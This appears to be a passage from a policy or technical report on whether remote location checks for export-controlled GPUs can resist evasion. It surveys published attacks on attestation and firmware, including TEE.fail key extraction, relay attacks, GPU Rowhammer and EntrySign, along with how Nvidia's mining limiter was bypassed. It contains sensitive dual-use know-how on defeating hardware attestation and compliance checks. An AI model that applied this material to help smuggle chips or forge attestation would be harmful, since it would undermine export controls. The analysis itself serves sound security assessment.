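A secure enclave is also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Besides SGX, Intel offers the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and AMD offers the similar SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked all three on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the affected models.

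The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an instrument record the traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). Chuang's team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser. Estimates of the cost of attacking a GPU could prove equally wrong once someone looks for a cheaper method.

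The memory traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always looks the same. When Intel's software signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues learned what each encrypted entry looked like, then watched which ones the processor fetched during a single signing operation, which was enough to recover the key.

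On Intel machines, this gave Chuang and colleagues the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a machine's other attestation keys. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign any report as if it came from protected Intel hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. On AMD machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, rather than AMD's own attestation key.

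Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own and relies on the CPU's protected environment to establish trust in it. With a forged CPU report, they could present the Nvidia attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. A programming notebook and a chatbot interface both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

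The other computer's GPU signed its own report with its own key, and Chuang and colleagues used that report without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

A borrowed GPU, like any genuine GPU standing in for another, fails if the verifier checks its signature against the registered key. Borrowing would still work against a verifier who relied on the host to report which GPU was attached. The IAPS memo requires the host to relay only messages signed by the GPU, but if the verifier relies on CPU attestation to show that the host follows this rule, an owner with $1,000 of equipment can fake the evidence. A dishonest landmark operator can use the same equipment to fake evidence that its server runs unmodified software.

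Some relay attacks don't need a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol meant to ensure that a client is connected to the machine whose attestation it has checked. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented a relay, so a client could check a legitimate server but send its data to a malicious one.

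### Other attacks on memory and silicon

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack on older DDR4 servers that some of the same researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed another attack, Battering RAM, at about the same time. WireTap only observes memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM redirects it, giving the attacker access to protected memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers called the two attacks complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity.

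The table compares them with an invasive attack on a much simpler chip, the Raspberry Pi RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi offered a prize for extracting a secret from the chip, and the security company IOActive then used a focused ion beam to read its one-time-programmable memory. Cells that hold a 1 look different under the beam from cells that hold a 0.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Result |
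|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key in about 15 minutes |
| Ion-beam reading | Raspberry Pi RP2350 | Specialist laboratory | Contents of one-time-programmable memory |

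Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 interposers. Intel and AMD consider all these memory attacks out of scope because they require physical access. The Hacker News reports that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail and that there is no evidence of criminals using it. Intel cannot fix its memory encryption with an update, so affected processors will remain vulnerable as long as they are in service.

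Memory interposers are much less useful against a GPU. A server's memory modules can be unplugged, but an H100's main memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. To tap it, an attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues say risks permanent damage. Even then, the device key might never appear in the memory traffic, since only the SEC2 security processor can access the key.

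An attacker can target the stored key directly with an ion beam, but results from the RP2350 are weak evidence of how hard this would be on an H100, whose circuits are far smaller and denser. Two things may make the attack easier: the fuses that hold a key are probably larger than the transistors around them, and an attacker can approach from the back of the chip, where current designs have no wiring to block access. Nobody has published a demonstration on a chip like the H100.

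### What has come out of Nvidia's chips

Secrets stored in fuses have leaked from other Nvidia products. Temkin (2018) reported a flaw in the company's Tegra processors, which power consoles and tablets, that let an attacker run code before the chip blocked access to its secrets, exposing the contents of its fuses. Nvidia could not correct the flaw in chips already sold, because the faulty code was permanently built into them. Red Hot Cyber describes a later attack on the Tegra X2 in which a researcher induced faults during start-up to copy its boot code.

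The closest case to a data-centre GPU is the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same silicon as Nvidia's A100. In the conference talk *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) showed how to remove the card's limits on computing power and memory. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University had done something similar in June 2026 through a flaw in the card's security processor, without Nvidia's signing keys or opening the card. Neither is reported to have extracted a device key. The A100 also predates Nvidia's confidential computing, so even a full break would not show that an H100's key is exposed.

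GPUBreach, an attack by University of Toronto researchers on an RTX A6000 workstation card, takes over the whole computer in under 20 seconds. Their announcement doesn't mention a device key.

The lack of a known key extraction is only weak evidence that extraction is hard, because few people have had a reason to try. Krohn and Pry wanted a faster card, and an attacker who wants to defeat confidential computing can attack the CPU instead. If the Chip Security Act passes and exporters choose timed checks, a copied GPU key could be worth thousands of dollars to a smuggler.

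### What matters is the cost per chip

Each key identifies only one chip, so hiding 900 smuggled GPUs requires extracting 900 keys without ruining the chips. If someone found a GPU attack as quick as TEE.fail, this would take one person 225 hours, or about six working weeks.

The table shows how quickly the cost rises when attempts fail. The figures are invented, and they assume that a chip is worth $30,000 and that every failed attempt ruins one. The last column includes the cost of the attempts and the ruined chips, but not the equipment.

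| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Added cost per usable chip |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 99% | About $400 |
| $2,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $70,000 |

In the middle row, ruined chips account for $7,500 of the $10,000. If smuggled chips sold for $15,000 more than the smuggler paid, only the first two methods would be profitable. Equipment costs matter less for a large operation, since a $1 million machine adds only about $1,100 per chip when spread over 900 chips.

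A method that always destroys the chip is useless for copying individual keys, because each key would identify a chip that no longer exists. It could still be useful if it revealed a secret that many chips share, such as a key that decrypts firmware. The attacker could destroy one GPU to get that key, find a flaw in the decrypted firmware, and then use that flaw on all the others. Shen and Qin's attack shows how work on one chip can make others easier to attack. The research was difficult, but they have published their code, and repeating the attack on another processor requires no new research.

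### Detecting copies and cancelling keys

A verifier can detect a copied key if both holders use it. If a landmark in Singapore and another in Shanghai each get a reply within a millisecond, signed with the same key at nearly the same moment, the key must be in two places. Verifiers could also look for copies outside the location checks. Nvidia's online service receives a query when a verifier checks whether a GPU's certificates are still valid, so the use of one identity at two sites might appear in its logs.

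A careful smuggler can avoid this by never letting the real chip attest, in which case the buyer in Shenzhen loses only confidential computing. Having each chip count its signatures and report the total would not help either, because the copy could keep a consistent count on its own.

A verifier might instead try to expose a proxy that holds 900 keys by asking all 900 chips to perform a heavy computation at once. The proxy could not do the work itself, but could forward it to the real GPUs in Shenzhen. The extra 26 ms would be hard to notice in a computation lasting several seconds.

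If the verifier learns that someone has copied a key, Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate. The proxy's replies then fail verification, and the verifier can treat the chip like any other missing chip.

Responding is harder when an extraction method works on every chip of a model. If Nvidia revoked every H100's certificate, honest owners would fail their checks too, and a GPU can't get a new device key because its key is permanently fused in. An Intel machine can get a new identifier through a factory reset, according to the Ritual engineer's essay, and reports forged under the old identifier then fail against up-to-date endorsements. That helps an honest owner recover from an attack, but a smuggler would extract the key again.

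Manufacturers may also be slow to act. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed attacks on SGX in 2022. Revoking keys too readily would also cause problems, because attestation can fail for innocent reasons. Nvidia warns that when its diagnostics permanently disable a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, the chip's measurements change and older drivers may report a mismatch.

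### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint of the chip. Many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it, which differs from chip to chip, is recorded as the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale, and a landmark would later send one of those seeds as a challenge.

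Researchers tested 24 rented H200s using two seeds and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. With eight runs as the reference, they matched the remaining runs to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took two runs and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

Those figures measure how well the method picks one GPU out of 24. A landmark would have the easier task of checking whether a reply matches the one chip it is supposed to come from, but it would have to check far more chips. If 1.2% of honest checks failed in a fleet of 100,000 chips, each round would produce 1,200 false alarms. Tee and Happel also haven't tested whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, power cycles or changes in temperature.

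Timing is a bigger problem, since a variation of just 1% in the 2.9-second run could hide a distance of 2,900 km by fibre. To limit a chip's distance to 500 km, the verifier would need to know the run time to within 0.17%. Tee and Happel don't report how much the run time varied. Timing a quick signature and checking the fingerprint separately would not solve the problem, because a proxy with the copied key could sign in Singapore while the real GPU computed the fingerprint in Shenzhen.

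The recorded seeds are also a new secret to protect. Daily checks for five years would use 1,825 seeds. Running each one eight times for reference would take the manufacturer nearly 12 hours per chip before sale. If the list of seeds leaked, an owner could run them all once in about 90 minutes, save the answers and ship the GPU abroad. A server in Singapore could then return the right fingerprint for every challenge.

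Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. The map barely changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, and a classifier distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. The two are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units respectively. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show they can distinguish two chips of the same model, and cite earlier research for that. This limitation matters because a smuggler would presumably replace an H100 with another H100.

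Their map also doesn't depend on a fresh challenge. They argue that a proxy could not reproduce the registered GPU's map, but an owner could record the map before moving the chip and have the proxy send the recording. Tee and Happel added seeds to prevent this. Neither method is ready to replace device keys, though inspectors could use a fingerprint to check that a GPU in front of them matches its record.

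### Using location to make up for stolen keys

Since TEE.fail, some TEE users have turned to location verification because they no longer trust the keys. Many blockchain networks had let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it was. Chuang and colleagues report that such networks now seem to be adopting proofs that a machine is in a secure data centre, where an attacker can't easily attach an interposer. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, says that attestation shows what code is running but not where. For example, the Ritual engineer could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement, and the Intel attestation would look exactly like one from Google's cloud.

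This is circular if the proof of location relies on the same key, because someone with a copied key could pass both checks.

Someone other than the key's holder has to vouch for the location to avoid the circularity. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a protected virtual machine's attestation to credentials from the cloud provider that runs the data centre. Intel has published a way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor, though according to the Ritual engineer's essay, the tools for it have not yet shipped. These approaches require trusting whoever controls the building, which may be reasonable for a Google data centre, but in a smuggling case the operator may be the suspect.

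Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter option, in which users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. For export control, that would require a chip registry and someone independent of the owner to inspect the site.

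## Reverse engineering: tampering with firmware and drivers

An evader who can't extract a device key might instead change the software that controls how the GPU uses it. A GPU with intact firmware already signs any valid challenge its host passes on, so an evader doesn't need to alter the firmware just to get signatures. But altered firmware might leak the key to a proxy in Singapore, sign faster to create timing slack, or keep working after a licence has run out.

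### From boot code to reporting program

When an H100 powers on, its Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP runs code from read-only memory inside the GPU and completes its own secure boot before the host loads the Nvidia driver. Gu and colleagues describe an external root of trust on some boards, a separate Microchip controller that also checks the FSP's firmware.

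The driver then sends the FSP a message containing the address of the next piece of firmware in the host's memory, a cryptographic fingerprint, a public key and a signature. If these pass the FSP's check, it starts that firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. That firmware then copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. In the boot sequence that an Nvidia engineer described on the company's forum, SEC2, the security processor with access to the device key, comes last.

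| Layer | Who can change it | What a change could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code in the GPU's read-only memory | Nobody after manufacture | Control of everything that starts later |
| Signed firmware | The owner can swap the files, but the GPU should run only versions that Nvidia signed | Removal of licence checks, faster signing, possibly the device key |
| Stored settings | The owner, through supported commands | Features switched on or off, such as memory error correction |
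| Driver on the host | The owner | Challenges delayed, dropped or sent elsewhere |
| Reporting program on the host | The owner | Silence, or false values for anything the GPU does not sign |

Nvidia can't change the boot code either, so a flaw there lasts as long as the chip, as happened with its Tegra X1 processor.

Outsiders can inspect little of this. Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GSP and SEC2 hand over to each other inside the GPU. In the kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can do this on Blackwell. They also scanned an H100's control registers, the addresses through which a host reads and changes the GPU's state. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 still returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has published no specification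 that explains them. Census Labs, which tested H100s in Google's cloud, also lists among the system's limitations that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware. This secrecy slows attackers down, but it also leaves regulators relying largely on Nvidia to find and disclose flaws.

### What the owner gains by changing the host's software

Changing the driver is easy because Nvidia publishes the source code of the part that runs with full privileges on the host. An owner can just as easily replace a reporting program, such as the Fleet Intelligence agent, or block its connection.

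The host keeps some influence over the GPU even with confidential computing on. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GSP encrypt their messages but leave the message queue's bookkeeping data exposed. A hostile host could therefore reorder, repeat or omit commands, but not rewrite them.

The host can also withhold or delay a landmark's challenge, but it can't sign the reply without the GPU's private key. If the check requires the GPU's signature, altering the reporting program therefore achieves no more than disconnecting the chip or slowing its replies would.

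### How altered firmware should give itself away

Altered firmware first has to pass the signature check. If it did, measured boot should still expose it. In measured boot, the GPU derives its attestation key partly from fingerprints of its firmware, so a GPU running altered firmware would sign the challenge with a key the verifier had never seen. The altered firmware could not calculate the old key unless it could also read the fused secret. The GPU's report would also contain a measurement that didn't match Nvidia's reference value.

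However, a measurement taken at start-up shows only what the GPU loaded. Nvidia tells customers that attestation proves a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware", but this holds only if nobody has taken over the firmware since it started. Someone who exploits a flaw in genuine signed firmware leaves the measurements and the attestation key unchanged.

How much that person gains depends on where the flaw is. A flaw in the GSP's firmware might remove a usage limit but should not reveal the device key, which only SEC2 can access. A flaw in SEC2's firmware could be far worse because it might expose that key. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate, so anyone who obtained the device key could certify their own key and claim to be running any version.

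On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the most privileged firmware "has access to pretty much everything on the chip", according to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation. Pry reportedly unlocked the CMP 170HX mining card, which suggests that such firmware can contain exploitable flaws, although that card lacks Hopper's measured boot.

### Changing GPU memory after the checks

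The GSP's main firmware stays in the GPU's memory after it passes its signature check. If someone could alter that memory, they might change the firmware without changing its measurement.

Rowhammer is a way to alter memory without permission to write to it. A program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *GPUHammer*, by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, was the first demonstration of this on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000.

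Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used the same effect to take control of an A6000's memory. They targeted page tables, which record what memory each program may use:

1. They found places in memory where bits flip reliably, and steered one of their own program's page tables into one of them.
2. They flipped a bit so that an entry in this table pointed to a second page table.
3. They edited the second table to give their program access to all of the GPU's memory.

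The program could then read other programs' secrets. Lin and colleagues recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 runs of an encryption example. They also changed one instruction in a shared library on the GPU, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues then took over the host through the driver, which used values written by the GPU without checking them. In one place the driver had room for 16 blocks of data but copied as many as the GPU specified. When they set the number to 17, the extra block overwrote the driver's own records, and they used this to gain administrator access to the machine. They found dozens of other places where the driver fails to check such values.

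This attack is alarming for a cloud company, whose customers should never control its servers. A smuggler is already the administrator, so he would gain only control of the GPU's memory. The usual defences also matter less against someone who controls the machine. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and an owner can turn it off.

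GPUBreach also requires the card's error correction to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) removed this restriction by accessing the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows used to evade the memory's built-in defence. On the A6000, this produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but with that many flips, some blocks had two or three. After four days of preparation, the attack gained control of memory in under two minutes with error correction on. A smuggler could skip that work, because a card's owner can turn error correction off.

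None of these papers reports changing the GSP's firmware or reading a device key. Rowhammer might reach protected firmware, because it flips bits without writing to the target rows, but nobody has published such an attack. The A6000 also uses a different type of memory from the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues got no bit flips on the A30, an HBM card, or on the newer L4 and L40. They caution that a more sophisticated hammering pattern might work on those cards. The GPUBreach paper lists the attack's effect under confidential computing as unknown.

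GPUThor might still help a dishonest owner explain a missing card. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 raised the fault flag that qualifies a card for replacement under warranty. A verifier who accepts a breakdown as the reason a card has stopped responding should therefore ask for the card as well as the fault record.

### EntrySign: a flaw in the signature check itself

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in how several generations of AMD processors check the signatures on AMD's microcode patches. Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions.

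A signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file, not the file itself. This is safe only if nobody can build a different file with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated its fingerprints with a function called CMAC, according to the researchers' explanation reproduced by Openwall (2025). CMAC is meant for parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can build matching files. TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key from a published American standard since its first Zen processors. The researchers could therefore write their own patches, which the processors accepted as AMD's.

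*EntrySign*, by a Google engineer who goes by spq (2025), reports that the flaw affects all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5. The attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which every owner has. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-56161*, the flaw results in a loss of confidentiality and integrity for virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect.

EntrySign affects the CPU, so it can't be used to forge a GPU's signature. Like TEE.fail, it threatens location checks that rely on the CPU to show that the host is running honest relay software. Nobody has published a comparable flaw in the H100's check. According to the kernel documentation, that check uses SHA-384, a standard fingerprint function without CMAC's weakness. But AMD's mistake remained for years in processors that many experts had studied, and the code that performs Nvidia's check is closed-source.

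### Returning to an older version

Even after a manufacturer fixes a flaw, evaders may be able to reinstall the flawed version because its signature is still valid. Binarly (2025) warned that attackers could return AMD systems to a vulnerable state. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes running custom microcode on unpatched machines after AMD had released fixes for some of its processors.

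A protected virtual machine can confirm through the attestation report that its host has AMD's fix, according to an AMD statement in SecurityWeek. The owner can still keep the old version, but a remote verifier can refuse to trust a host that runs it.

The same approach would work for most flaws in GPU firmware, since a landmark could reject the old version's attestation key. It would not work if the old version exposed the device key, because the evader could then forge a report for the newest version. In that case the chip itself has to refuse to run old firmware.

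It isn't clear how strictly Nvidia's chips block firmware downgrades. Nvidia says it added firmware revocation during the Turing and Ampere generations. For Hopper servers that use its Secure AI features, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a downgrade from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the change, or only that Nvidia won't help customers who try it. But Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a section called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so owners can reverse at least some updates.

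Even strict rollback protection takes effect only after an owner has installed the newer version. A smuggler can therefore keep new chips in their boxes until someone finds a flaw in their original firmware, and then exploit it without a rollback.

### Replaceable parts on the board

An owner can also replace parts on the circuit board around the GPU. Replacing the external root of trust with a controller that approves anything would remove one of the two checks on the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot code would still perform the other, so the swap would achieve little unless the owner had a second flaw to exploit.

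This controller has its own firmware, which the owner updates from the host. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note describes an H100 server on which the update failed because the host's secure boot blocked direct access to the hardware. Dell's solution is to turn secure boot off. A verifier therefore can't treat disabled secure boot on the host as evidence of cheating, since an honest owner may have been following the manufacturer's instructions.

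Other board components store start-up firmware and settings. If a registry identified chips by a number stored in one of these components, an owner could transfer a chip's identity by moving the component to another board. Identifying the chip by a key fused into the GPU prevents this.

### Updating chips already sold

Nvidia can publish new firmware, but the operator has to install it. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, activating an update to the external root of trust on an H100 server involves cutting the power completely, for example by unplugging every power supply. This makes remote updates impractical without the operator's help, so the verifier's main way to press for an update is to reject old versions after a deadline.

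Honest owners may also miss the deadline. In the Nvidia forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, users could not set up confidential computing because their cards' firmware was too old. One group eventually got the new version from the company that sold them the hardware. A buyer whose reseller had gone out of business might have had more trouble.

Suppose Nvidia fixes a serious flaw, and 5% of 100,000 chips with honest owners still lack the update at a 90-day deadline. Enforcing the deadline would produce 5,000 false alarms. Extending it by another 90 days would spare most of those owners but double the time an evader could exploit the flaw without failing the version check.

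The AMD case involved another delay. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) notice explains that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's maker, so neither AMD nor the operating system's publisher can deliver it alone.

According to Nvidia, measured boot and a root of trust inside the GPU arrived only with Hopper, so older GPUs such as the A100 can't prove what firmware they are running in the way an H100 can. Scher and Thiergart expect remote location checks to need newly made chips or a second processor fitted beside existing ones. Fitting that processor would require access to each machine, which the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to refuse.

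## A deployed limit: how Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate was defeated

Few people have had a reason to attack the firmware of a data-centre GPU, so Nvidia's gaming cards are a better test of what happens when many owners want to remove a restriction. In 2021 the company began limiting how fast these cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and later sold the limited versions under the label Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Miners restored full speed on one model within three weeks and on most of the others within a year, and nobody is known to have broken Nvidia's cryptography to do it.

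### What the limiter detected

Until September 2022, Ethereum miners competed to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner earned coins. Each guess meant running data through a hash function. Miners give their speed, or hash rate, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). GPUs are good at hashing, so miners bought gaming cards in bulk during a chip shortage. According to The Block's *Nvidia* (2021), Ethereum miners took in more than $2 billion in May 2021.

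Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia did not list the attributes. It also launched a separate line of mining processors without display outputs, so it had a commercial reason to keep the gaming and mining markets separate. The CMP 170HX, which Krohn and Pry later unlocked, belongs to that line.

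An owner can replace a driver, so a limit in the driver alone would not have lasted long. The next day, Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware) prevented the limiter's removal. Nvidia did not explain the handshake further, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes signature checks on both the BIOS and the driver, so an owner couldn't simply edit either one.

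Signatures protected the limiter's code but did not help it detect mining. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) predicted that someone might trick the card into not detecting mining.

### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows preview programme. It contained internal development code that turned off the limiter in some configurations. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, dates the news to 15 March. Some earlier reports of a hack were wrong because the miners were mining a different coin, Ravencoin.

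Notebookcheck reported that the new driver raised the RTX 3060's hash rate from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. The driver passed the signature check because Nvidia itself had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiry date and copies kept circulating. One owner was still using it in November 2021 and reported 49 MH/s, worth about $4 a day (BananarSpliters, 2021, *GIGABYTE VISION 3060 12GB*).

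Some of Nvidia's other checks still worked. The card checked for a monitor and for how many data lanes connected it to the computer, since large mining rigs often attach each card through a single-lane riser cable. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, miners who wanted to run several cards at full speed could not use riser cables and had to plug a dummy HDMI connector into each card. The driver also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

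Nvidia could fix only the cards it had not yet shipped. On 29 April it released driver 466.27, which was required for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May, according to its *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver* announcement. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in the new chips to block older BIOS versions, and that the newer BIOS blocked older drivers. Cards that miners already owned still worked with driver 470.05.

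### Partial unlocks and a fake one

In late May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. By the quarter that ended in October, it covered nearly all of Nvidia's shipments of that generation of desktop gaming cards, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. This gave anyone who could bypass the limit a large market.

NBMiner, a mining program, did so first. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that version 39.0, released in August, raised the Ethereum hash rate from 50% of full speed to between 68% and 70%. That increased a card's income by up to 40%. Users could set the target speed, which was 68% by default. NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.0* release notes warn that a higher target made the card more likely to enter a "lock state", in which it mined much more slowly.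 The limiter was evidently still running, and NBMiner kept the card just below whatever triggered it.

The workaround failed with one Windows driver, version 471.11. Nvidia could therefore interfere with such programs by changing the driver, but miners did not have to install the new one.

In October another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% by mining two coins at once, with about 30% of the card's capacity going to Ethereum and 70% to a coin such as Ravencoin. HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* adds that the card needed enough memory for both coins' datasets. Mining two coins also avoided detection, since the limiter was designed to detect Ethereum mining and a card mostly mining another coin didn't trigger it.

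The only widely publicised tool that was supposed to change the BIOS was a fraud. A GitHub user called Sergey advertised the "LHR v2 Unlocker" in February 2022, the same month that thieves stole data from Nvidia before demanding that it remove the limiter. The tool supposedly also required a special driver from private servers. *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* (Sims, 2022) reports that the program left the hash rate unchanged and infected the user's computer.

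### The full unlock and the end of Ethereum mining

NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and reported in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* that the hash rate rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. The 77 MH/s starting rate was about 70% of full speed, so it probably included a partial unlock.

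Two cards with a newer version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, could not be unlocked at first. Twelve days later, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported a 90% unlock for that version.

NiceHash did not reveal its method. Mann (2022) suggests in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* that this was to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. The unlock was built into the company's mining program and at first worked only against older versions of the limiter. This pattern looks more like the result of a better way to avoid detection than of a forged signature, although a flaw in the driver could also produce it.

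Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, in a change called the Merge, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, which uses a nearly identical algorithm, and found that a new driver raised the hash rate from 75 to 103 MH/s. A driver signed by Nvidia could therefore turn off the limit on a card already sold, as version 470.05 had done by accident.

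### How long it held and what it cost miners

On the original RTX 3060, the limit held for 18 days, at least against Windows users who could satisfy the remaining checks. On the cards that followed in late May 2021, it held at full strength for about 11 weeks and in weakened form for about 38 more weeks.

The table gives a rough estimate of what this cost the owner of one such card. The estimate assumes that the card started mining on 31 May 2021 and would have earned $4 a day at full speed. It excludes electricity costs and changes in the price of Ethereum.

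| Period | Days | Share of full income | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until NBMiner's partial unlock, 15 August 2021 | 76 | 50% | $152 |
| Until dual mining, 8 October 2021 | 54 | 70% | $65 |
| Until NiceHash's full unlock, 7 May 2022 | 211 | 70% to 100% | $0 to $253 |

The total loss is between $217 and $470, or 16% to 34% of what an unlimited card would have earned. The lower figure assumes that the second coin in dual mining paid as well as Ethereum, which is generous.

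NiceHash's unlock came too late to make buying new cards worthwhile. In May 2022, Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti made a profit of about $3.50 a day and that a new card would take nearly a year to pay for itself. Mining ended 131 days after the announcement, so at that rate the card would have earned at most about $460.

It is much less certain whether the limiter moved many cards from miners to gamers. Miners could still buy limited cards and run them at half speed or better, so the limiter's presence on 80% of new cards in mid-2021 doesn't establish that most went to gamers, as TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* inferred. Sims also notes that card prices remained very high throughout 2021. Sales of the dedicated mining processors fell short of Nvidia's expectations. According to HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker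 Tool?*, they brought in $266 million in the mid-2021 quarter, when Nvidia had expected $400 million, and $24 million two quarters later. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much of its demand came from mining.

### How far the precedent applies to location verification

The limiter's task was harder than checking location. It had to infer from the card's behaviour whether the owner was mining, without slowing down games or other legitimate work, so it had to leave some margin for activity that only resembled mining. NBMiner exploited that margin. A landmark server requests a signature on a fresh random number, and the signature is either valid or not, so an evader has no activity to disguise and can't get a partial bypass like NBMiner's 70% unlock.

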